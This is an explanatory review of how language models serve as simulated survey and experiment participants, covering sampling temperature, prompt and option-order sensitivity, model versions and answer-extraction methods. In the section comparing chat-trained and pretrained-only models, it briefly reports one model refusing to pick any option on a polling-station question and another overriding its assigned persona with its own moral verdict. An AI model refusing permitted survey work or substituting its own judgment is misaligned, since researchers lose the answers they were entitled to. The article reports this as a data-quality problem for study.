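# Language models as simulated survey and experiment participants: why their answers are unstable, and how to separate the model's behaviour from the persona's

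## What a simulated participant is and how it produces an answer

A simulated participant is a large language model that a researcher prompts to answer a survey, or take part in an experiment, as a person would. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A dataset of simulated participants' answers is called a silicon sample, and researchers use it in place of human data or alongside it. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and marketing researchers have built silicon samples since about 2022. They use them to try out questionnaires, pilot experiments, guess at opinion in hard-to-reach groups, and sometimes predict the results of experiments on people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) lists Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the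 companies that market synthetic participants or panels.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, print a complete prompt of the kind now in use. They drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, an academic survey of attitudes, and built one simulated participant from each person's record. The prompt opens with "You are role-playing as a consumer with these attributes", although none of the questions concern shopping. The printed example then lists the attributes: Poland, 47 years old, female, a town or small city, 14 years of education, paid work, a household of three, coping on present income, good health. Another 21 lines describe her values, for example that treating people equally is "very much like me" and being rich is only "a little like me". This description of a person is the persona. It is followed by the question "How worried are you about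 climate change?", five options from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried", and an instruction to return one of them word for word. A short program converts the returned words into a number.

Each of the 15 questions in the study went to the model in a separate call, with no record of the other answers. The simulated Polish woman's answers about climate and trust are therefore linked only by her description.

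### From the prompt to the answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A three-word answer takes several draws, but if the options are numbered, a single token can give the answer. If the model assigns 0.6 to option 1, 0.3 to option 2 and 0.1 to option 3, one call returns one of the three, and a thousand calls return option 1 about 600 times.

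A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can use them directly instead of drawing answers. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, compute the probability of each permitted answer and divide it by the sum of these probabilities, Z. The results equal the shares of valid answers that an endless series of runs would give. Z also measures how often the model produces a permitted answer. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1 and only then looked at the outcome of the experiment, which kept them from choosing a wording for the result it gave. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, read the probabilities of the option digits in two open models and found that the digits carried more than 99% of the total probability on average. They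 used drawn answers for GPT-6.1-Sol because the interface through which they reached it exposes no probabilities.

### Temperature

Most samplers have a setting called temperature, T, which makes the draw more or less spread out. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … + p_k^(1/T))

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0 the exponent 1/T is undefined, so software takes the most probable token every time, which matches the formula's limit as T approaches 0.

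| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Chance that two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the sum of the squared shares. Temperature evidently changes both how often a simulated participant repeats its answer and what share of the whole sample picks each option.

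The sampler applies the formula token by token, so the table is exact only for single-token answers. "Not at all worried" and "Not very worried" start with the same word, so temperature acts first on the choice of "Not" and then again on what follows it. The shares of the complete answers can therefore differ from what the formula gives for whole options. With some models, the researcher can't change the temperature. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0, but GPT-5-mini only runs at its fixed default of 1.

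### What the spread of the draws stands for

Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 would choose option 1, 30 option 2 and 10 option 3, and that a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to those options for each of 100 simulated counterparts. At T = 1, the simulated poll would roughly match the people's answers. But people mostly keep their views, whereas a second round with the same simulated participants would change 54 of the 100 answers on average. The spread across draws reflects the model's uncertainty about how the text continues, and nothing in the procedure ties it to differences between people.

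Asking a persona the same question repeatedly does not reproduce the variation among people who fit its description. In Suchecki and Florès's human data, the persona's 31 attributes predicted about 19% of the variance in answers. The other 81% came from everything the persona omits, from personal history to the mood of the day. If each draw represented a different person who fits the description, repeated draws for one persona should vary by about that much. Suchecki and Florès asked 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini personas each question three times, and the variation between runs was only 12% of that amount.

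Noise can also be too large. Bang and colleagues used an American study in which the same people answered the same questions ten days apart. People's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B crossed it in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under common set-ups, such as higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to hold mixed views. Anyone who surveyed them twice would report a shift in opinion that never happened. Under nearly all the set-ups, simulated people running on another open model, Gemma, crossed the midpoint less often than real people did. The size of the noise therefore depends on the model, and in neither case does it substitute for lasting differences between people.

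Those lasting differences tend to be too small. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared simulated and human answers in four datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a typical question was 49% to 63% of the human one; in the fourth, a US election survey, it was 99%. The shortfall also appears outside opinion questions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models and 45 configurations on listing words that begin with a given letter. None varied as much as people do, and pooling several models did not close the gap.

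### Four ingredients, and two meanings of "base model"

A simulated participant's answer depends on the base model, the specification, the question format and the sampling settings. One full set of these choices is a configuration. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulated participant as a model plus a specification, which is everything that turns the model into a participant, including the role instruction, the persona, and any memory or tools. In the Polish example, the base model is GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the specification is the consumer role with its 31 attributes. The question format in that example includes the English wording, the five labels, their fixed order, and the rule of one question per call. Liu and colleagues argue that a specification is never neutral, because it reflects a guess about which features of people matter for the behaviour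 under study. They criticise most earlier evaluations for testing the model and the set-up together, which makes it impossible to tell which of them produced the result.

The term "base model" has two meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for the model underneath the participant, whatever training it has had. Many machine-learning papers use it only for a model that has gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares the two stages by testing "unaligned" and "aligned" versions of six open models as silicon samples. "Pretrained-only model" is a safer name for the early stage and leaves "base model" free for the sense that Liu and colleagues give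 it. When a paper attributes a result to "the base model", the reader has to check whether the study compared different models, such as GPT and Claude, or one model before and after its chat training.

### Where the practice came from

Two papers that first appeared in 2022 started it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the silicon sample. They worked with GPT-3, the model that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 was a pretrained-only model, which continues a document and takes no orders, so they wrote short first-person backstories from the records of real respondents in US surveys and let the model carry on from there. Critics had treated bias in such models as one uniform lean. Argyle and colleagues argued that the bias is fine-grained and differs with the group that the text describes, which means that the right description should bring out that group's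 own pattern of answers. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, found evidence for it in American politics, and proposed silicon samples as a way to explore hypotheses before paying for fieldwork. (Cummins has since rerun their third study in 66 other configurations, and the agreement with the human data ranged from weak to strong.)

Aher and colleagues simulated experiments instead of surveys. Each persona was only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Huang". In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The researchers tested 10,000 pairs of names on all eleven possible offers. With the largest model they used for this game, simulated players almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to what people do. With the smaller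 models, the acceptance rate barely changed with the offer.

Aher and colleagues also recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a stranger what appear to be increasingly strong electric shocks. At each of up to 30 shock levels, the model wrote what the participant did, and the researchers used a follow-up prompt to classify the text as a shock or a refusal. Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end of the series, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, so the researchers also wrote a new obedience scenario.

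In their last experiment, Aher and colleagues asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the temperature at which aluminium melts. People's guesses vary widely. With the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the typical simulated participant gave exactly the correct figure, and the middle half of the answers were identical. The researchers call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

### Reliability and validity

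Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well that result matches what it is meant to measure. For a simulated participant, that means people's answers. The simulated crowd's answers to the aluminium question are reliable but not valid, because the crowd answers 660 degrees each time, which is useless as a measure of what people believe about aluminium.

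Survey questions can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to see. Suchecki and Florès asked their simulated Europeans how interested they were in politics. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of the real respondents' answers. One in five real respondents was not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated participants. Gemini ran at temperature 0, so a second run should return nearly the same data, and a researcher who checked only for repeatability would find nothing wrong.

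Validity also depends on the purpose. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, follow the standards for psychological testing, under which simulated answers are valid for a use if they support the same interpretations as human answers would. They examined fourteen "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale and writes no text. Most of these return identical output for identical input, so their reliability, in the sense of repeatability, is close to perfect. They tested the models on a 68-question survey of Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of 100 real respondents. Averaged over respondents, the probabilities came much closer to the human answer distributions than the single rounded answers derived from them. But for all fourteen models, the probabilities predicted each employee's answers less well than the frequencies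 with which the other employees had chosen each option.

The overall shares can also be right when no single answer is dependable, as in the sample of 100 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting the temperature to 0 would make each of those participants consistent, but it would also turn a correct 60–30–10 split into 100–0–0.

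## Choosing the model and the sampling settings

### Model family and size

The choice of model can decide whether a simulation beats a blind guess. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, which included opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. They scored each prediction Q against the human shares P and a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same share:

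S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform guess scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, including OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a small chat-trained model, which scored −21.4. Within a model family, each doubling of the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) raised the score by roughly the same amount. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The warning about small models will probably stay relevant for longer, because researchers often choose them to save money.

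Polling shows a similar spread between models. G. Elliott Morris and the company Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, compared simulated answers with a real poll (2025). The simulated shares for Donald Trump's approval and for voting intention were off by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, according to the result quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), different models answered a symptom questionnaire without any persona, and their scores covered nearly the whole scale.

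Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested stability separately with PERSIST, a framework covering 25 open models of 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and more than two million responses. The models filled in two personality questionnaires with 5-point scales, the Big Five Inventory (44 statements) and the Short Dark Triad (27). In the main experiment, each model went through the statements one by one in a single conversation, at temperature 0, in 250 random orders. The researchers calculated how much the answer to each statement varied across the orders.

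Larger models varied less, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation stayed above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is modest for one question, but it arose with random drawing switched off. The larger models may have varied less partly because their trait scores moved towards the ends of the scale, outside the usual human range, where answers have less room to vary. Most of these runs used a plain assistant persona, so 0.3 is not an error margin for simulated Europeans or voters. A Buddhist monk persona lowered the figure, and a persona with schizophrenia raised it.

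### Chat-trained or pretrained-only

Most researchers use a chat-trained model because it follows instructions and returns answers in the requested format. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, argues that this default is wrong. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever people wrote next, so it has to cover many kinds of writer. Chat training rewards preferred replies and concentrates the probability on a few polite, helpful styles. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly describes the assistant as one of a vast range of characters that a language model can simulate. A chat-trained model given a persona may therefore answer as the assistant imitating a person.

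Kang compared seven models before and after chat training, using five collections of conversations. On Reddit threads, the chat-trained Qwen3-14B assigned an average probability per token of about 30% to its own replies and about 1% to what people had written. For the pretrained-only version, the figures were about 5% and 8%. In a travel-planning task, the simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the other side opened with "how are you?", a real person just said they were fine, while a chat-trained model immediately brought up Covid-friendly places with outdoor seats. Chat-trained models put three to seven times as many wishes into each message as people did.

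Kang also reports a survey test, which is closer to rating-scale research than the conversations are. It used eight questions about food and health from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center. The test measured differences by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, for two sets of answers to match. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.057 apart. Depending on the form of the persona, the pretrained-only Llama-3-70B was 0.227 to 0.254 from the human answers, and its chat-trained version was 0.413 to 0.462 away. The pretrained-only Llama-3-8B was 0.383 to 0.454 away, almost as far as the large chat-trained model, so choosing a pretrained-only model doesn't make up for choosing a small one.

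Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that results in this field conflict because studies mix up two tasks. A model can answer as one individual after another, with the researcher adding up the answers, or it can state directly what percentage of a population would choose each option. They tested three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In the first task, the models gave free-text interview answers, which another model sorted into the survey's options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human shares, so lower is better.

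| Model pair | Individual answers, pretrained-only | Individual answers, chat-trained | Stated percentages, pretrained-only | Stated percentages, chat-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The pretrained-only models clearly do best at individual answers, but on this measure they hardly beat the uniform guess, which scored 0.271. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors. They also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while chat-trained models roughly doubled them. The lowest error, 0.142, came from asking Claude Opus 4.6, a chat-trained model, for percentages. A researcher who needs only the overall shares should probably do that. This method produces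 no individual participants, though, so it cannot show how one person's answers relate to each other.

In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the pretrained-only models but asked the chat-trained ones for percentages. The best pretrained-only model scored only 15.9, which could reflect this difference in method as well as the lack of chat training. Their breakdown by question is more useful, and shows that across 13 model pairs, chat training raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed and lowered it where opinion was most divided. The gain disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a two-option question means a split of roughly 76 to 24.

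The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. Chat-trained models can refuse to answer. Kang quotes a refusal from DeepSeek-R1, which would not choose any option on a question about closing polling stations in Democratic areas. Another chat-trained model gave its own moral verdict on the same subject and ignored the life story in the prompt. Pretrained-only models can go off topic. Asked for the story of its life, one began an answer and then drifted into the credits of a music performance. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), pretrained-only models gave a much larger share of invalid answers than chat-trained models did, while less than 1% of people's answers were invalid. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretrained-only models also remain sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

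One compromise is to let a pretrained-only model write several candidate answers and have a chat-trained model pick one without editing it. In Kang's conversation tests, this kept nearly all the variety. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) similarly filters out implausible or inappropriate answers. A filter may also discard answers that are odd but human, so studies should report its rejection rate. Companies don't release pretrained-only versions of their strongest models, which limits all of these options to open models.

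### Version

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can change it while keeping the same name. The provider can replace the model with a newly trained one, change the hidden instructions that precede the user's text, add a safety filter, or compress the model to make it cheaper to run. The researcher's code still works, and the output may not reveal the change.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, but the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A successful check against human data therefore applies only to the model offered under that name at the time of the check.

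Researchers should use a dated version of a model instead of its general name when the provider offers one. An open model whose files the researcher has saved is safer still, because providers eventually retire dated versions. With any hosted model, it makes sense to run a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of data collection and compare the answers. In an experiment, the conditions should run in mixed order over the same hours. If the control group runs on Monday and the treatment group on Friday, an unannounced update in between will look like a treatment effect.

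A newer model version isn't necessarily better for a given survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024–2025 with opinions that Pew collected in 2019, and they note that nobody knows which year's public these models simulate.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature 1 is the natural starting point for draws that should reflect the model's own probabilities. Researchers often raise the temperature because their simulated participants all give the same answer. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs.

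Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make answers more varied. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their chat-trained models at 1.5 to get more variety, but measured by shared word pairs, the answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as those of the pretrained-only models.

High temperatures also produce nonsense, especially in free text. Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1 equally. The sampler picks an unsuitable token 10% of the time at temperature 1, 83% at 1.5 and 97% at 2. Real probabilities are less tidy, but the same effect makes text become incoherent rather suddenly as the temperature rises. Stray words, other languages and answers that match no option start to appear.

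A second setting, top-p, cuts off unlikely tokens. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those. This keeps improbable tokens out of free text, but it can also remove a minority answer from a survey. If three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.9, the first two reach the limit, so the third never appears and the split becomes 67 to 33. About 3% of the people in Morris's poll answered "don't know". If a model gave that option 3% and ranked it last, a top-p of 0.95 would remove it. For single-token answers, a top-p of 1 avoids the problem.

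### What temperature 0 does not fix

Even at temperature 0, which switches off random drawing, identical prompts sometimes get different answers on real servers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and a server may group them differently depending on its hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. A fixed random seed doesn't help, because the differences arise before any drawing takes place.

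Even perfect repeatability would apply only to the exact prompt used. The main runs of PERSIST used temperature 0, and the answers still changed when only the order of the questions changed. Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and for the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering. A researcher who uses only one wording at temperature 0 won't see this variation, because every rerun returns the same figure.

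### Reasoning effort

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let the user set how much. So far this has shown little gain in accuracy, though it might plausibly help a model work through a detailed persona or a complicated game. In *SimBench*, o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was equally accurate with and without reasoning, at about 40% on questions about gender. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational a way to imitate answers that people often give by rule of thumb.

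Reasoning can also make answers less stable. In PERSIST, variation rose with the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning on than off for Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude (added for this experiment). Tosato and colleagues think that the models produce different justifications in different runs, which lead to different answers. The models were mostly more certain of their individual tokens even as their answers varied more, so high token probabilities don't indicate a stable answer. These runs used temperature 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at 0, so the result reflects reasoning combined with random sampling, which is how most people will use it. Low or no reasoning is a sensible default for attitude questions, unless a comparison with human data favours more.

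### Keeping earlier answers in the conversation

Unlike a human respondent, a model has access to its earlier answers only if the researcher keeps them in the prompt. Keeping them can make a simulated person more coherent, but it also lets one accidental answer influence all the later ones. Asking each question in a separate call prevents this and removes the effect of question order, but the simulated participants may then contradict themselves.

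The effect of conversation history seems to depend on model size. In PERSIST, history made the four largest models more consistent across paraphrased questions and the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Other results are mixed. History made seven models more consistent in *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues) but increased the variation in *LLMs and Personalities*. The only safe way to learn how history affects a particular model is to run a pilot with and without it.

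More consistency isn't always better, either. In Kang's survey test, which kept earlier answers in the prompt, the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B reached a Cronbach's alpha of up to 0.779, against 0.784 for people. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly a person's answers to related questions go together. The model scored this high partly by copying its previous answers, and its overall shares for each option were far from the human ones. Long runs of the same option number are a sign of this copying.

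Simulated participants drift gradually over long conversations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. A self-report questionnaire can miss this drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas with pronounced traits rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6 (a change of +0.20), but observer ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

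### What to record

The study's record should start with the model's exact version identifier, the provider, and the dates of the calls. For an open model, it should also name the software and numerical precision, since both can change the output. It should then list the temperature, top-p, any seed, the limit on answer length, the reasoning effort, the number of runs, and whether earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Settings left at their defaults should be included, because a provider can change them. The record should also keep the complete prompts and raw replies, not only the numbers extracted from them.

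A study should report the share of unusable answers separately, broken down by question and by persona. Refusals, invalid formats, cut-off replies and nonsense have different causes, and a valid "don't know" should not be counted as any of them. The rule for handling unusable answers also affects the results. PERSIST discards a whole run if one answer is invalid. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being invalid, that rule removes more than a third of all runs of a 44-question survey. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer leaves no gaps in the data, but it hides the failures. If refusals are concentrated on sensitive questions or in certain groups, the answers collected this way are a biased selection.

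## Wording the questions and collecting the answers

The World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, asks people how important family is in their life. It offers four options, from "Very important" to "Not important at all", and a separate "Don't know". Anyone who turns this item into a prompt has to choose an order for the options, labels such as letters or numbers, a layout, and an instruction. Two researchers who use the same model, persona and settings can still get different results because one lists "Very important" first and the other lists it last.

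Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, varied these features separately in four families of chat-trained models, at temperature 0 and without personas. For each question, they calculated the share of versions that produced the most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed. The table gives their average scores, with the family question as an illustration.

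| What changes | Example | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | "Not important at all" comes first | 0.328 | 0.485 |
| Layout | Options on one line instead of in a list | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Labels | 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of A, B, C, D | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Paraphrased instruction | "Pick the answer that fits best" for "Select one option" | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Spelling | "How importnat is family in your life?" | 0.917 | 0.938 |
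| Synonyms | "How significant is family in your life?" | 0.933 | 0.938 |

The presentation of the answers clearly mattered more than the wording of the question. A model that ignored the content and always picked the same position would score about 0.25 on a four-option question if every option took a turn there, and 0.328 is not far above that. The exact figure needs some caution, though, because the score was only 0.485 even on factual questions, which seems too low for models that usually answer school-level questions correctly wherever the right option appears. The scoring method alone can produce such a drop. If a program compares the letters a model returned instead of the options they stood for, a model that keeps choosing the same option looks inconsistent whenever the options move. Researchers who shuffle the options therefore have to convert each letter back to its option before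 comparing answers.

### The order of the options

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine chat-trained models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, again without personas. They asked each question in its original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times per form, which gave 167,400 answers. Reversing the order of the options made all nine models more likely to choose the option that had moved from first place to last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with the highest figure for Llama-3.1-8B and no other model close to it. These percentages depend partly on how often a model chose the option originally, since an option chosen 60% of the time cannot even double.

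A study that reverses the answer options should report whether each option keeps its number. In the example that Rupprecht and colleagues print, "Very important" is still numbered 1 after it moves to the end of the list. In their description of the method, the numbers stay in place, so the option would go from 1 to 5. Renumbering changes the direction of the scale as well as the positions of the options, and a model that associates high numbers with approval may react to that. In the printed example, reversal also moves "Don't know" from last place to first.

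Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change to the prompt. Reversing the answer options left the distribution unchanged on 69% of questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% with Llama-3.3-70B, 8% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smallest Llama. Noisy models score low on this measure because a model that draws its answers at random will rarely produce the same distribution twice, even from an unchanged prompt. The low figures for small models therefore reflect both random noise and sensitivity to order. Reversing the options and paraphrasing the question together reduced stability the most in eight of the nine models, and nearly all the models were less stable on longer scales than on short ones.

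When the researchers added a middle option to four-point scales, answers moved towards the centre in all the models. Removing "Don't know" had little effect on the larger models' answers. Keeping it can be informative because it gives a model a valid way to avoid a topic. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5-7B either chose "Don't know" or gave an invalid reply 91% of the time.

Even with a persona, a model's answers can depend on the order of the options. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with Phi-3-mini, a small model. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, both with a persona prompt and by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on posts from a Reddit forum for the group. They flipped the scale in half of the runs and converted all answers to a range from 0 to 1. Flipping moved the average by about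 0.20, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The shift was 0.17 to 0.23 with personas and 0.13 to 0.30 with fine-tuning, and in every group it was towards the options near the end of the list.

In the original order, the averages for the ten persona groups all lay between 0.44 and about 0.50, so the order of the options moved the average far more than the choice of group did. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the personas, because real differences between groups partly cancel out over many questions. Williams and colleagues attribute the order effect to the base model, since it appeared under both methods. That is plausible, but their figures for flipped scales don't include the model with neither persona nor fine-tuning, which would have tested this directly. They also suspect that Phi-3-mini's small size made the effect stronger.

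Their remedy was to keep half the runs in each order and convert the flipped answers back to the original scale. This balances the average but can distort the spread of opinion. If a model always picks the last of five options, half of its converted answers will be 5 and half will be 1. The average is 3, but the answers look like those of a public split between the two extremes. The two halves are therefore worth comparing before pooling them.

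### One question per call or the whole questionnaire

A researcher can ask each question in a separate call, ask the questions one after another in a conversation, or put the whole questionnaire into a single prompt. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) present a free Python tool that can switch between these three formats, shuffle questions and options, add typos, and change labels. They tested the formats on the feeling thermometer that Bisbee and colleagues had used. Ten models, given personas based on 7,530 American respondents, rated 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The error is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real ratings within subgroups of respondents, in points on the thermometer.

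| Presentation | Calls per participant | Input tokens | Running time for the whole test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question in a new conversation | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min | 14.73 |
| Questions one by one in the same conversation | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min | 14.18 |
| All questions at once | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min | 13.56 |

Asking everything at once was the cheapest method and the most accurate for this model, by about 8%, but with Gemma-3-4B the error rose from 16.39 to 17.62. In most models, the presentation of the questions hardly affected the accuracy of individual answers.

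The gain was largest on the question about gays and lesbians. When the prompt included the other questions and the model's own answers to them, the simulated ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, where more of the human ratings lay. Context therefore changes answers, but the design can't separate the effect of the other questions from the effect of the model's answers.

Kreutner and colleagues recommend asking all questions at once by default, after checking this with the model in use. That default may not suit personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) compared prompts containing one question with prompts containing ten. The longer prompts shifted scores towards socially desirable traits, and the shift was greater in larger and more recent models. A batch of such questions probably makes it obvious that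 the prompt is a personality test. Putting all of an experiment's questions in one prompt could similarly reveal the hypothesis.

### People react to wording too

Some of this sensitivity could be realistic. Survey researchers have known for decades that people lean towards early options when they read a list and towards late ones when an interviewer reads it aloud. Many people also choose the middle option when a scale has one. A good simulated participant should show these effects too, but its sensitivity is realistic only if it reacts to the same changes as people do, in the same direction and to a similar degree.

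Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested this in 2023 on nine models, including Llama 2 models and commercial models from OpenAI. They used five kinds of change that are known to bias people's answers and three, such as typos, that are known not to. The models generally didn't respond as people do to either group. Some of their answers moved significantly in the opposite direction to people's, and the changes that don't bias people also had significant effects. These models are now very old, but later work still shows a mismatch. Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models' preference for the last option to that of people in spoken interviews, but the models received a written list, and people who read a list tend to favour options near the beginning. The twentyfold increase also doesn't fit well with human behaviour, since Williams and colleagues describe order effects in people as generally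 modest.

This matters most to researchers who use silicon samples to try out a questionnaire. Even if two versions of a question get different simulated answers, people may well answer them the same way. A split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a human sample get different versions, can test this. If a simulation has reproduced the results of several such experiments, researchers have some reason to trust it on similar questions. Without that evidence, a wording effect in a silicon sample is mainly a reason to doubt the simulation.

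### Turning the output into an answer

The researcher also has to decide how to turn the model's output into one of the answer options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open models, using personas from four American and German political surveys. The methods fall into three families. In the first, a program reads the probabilities of the first token, so that "Don" counts towards Donald Trump. In the second, the model writes its answer while software blocks every token that could not be part of a valid reply. In one variant of this, the model states a probability for each option. In the third, the model answers freely and a second call sorts the text into the options.

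Ahnert and colleagues collected answers with four versions of the options, which were shown with or without index labels and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the answers for the same persona agreed across the versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
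|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Restricted choice | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted choice after written reasoning | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then sorted | 0.54 | 0.76 |

First-token probabilities also matched people's answers poorly. Restricted choice predicted individual votes best in all three election surveys, while stated probabilities were the most dependable method for predicting how answers were distributed within groups. Free text was about as stable as restricted choice but needed far more computation. The prompts described the model as a political scientist predicting someone's responses, so the ranking of methods might differ when the model is prompted to answer as that person.

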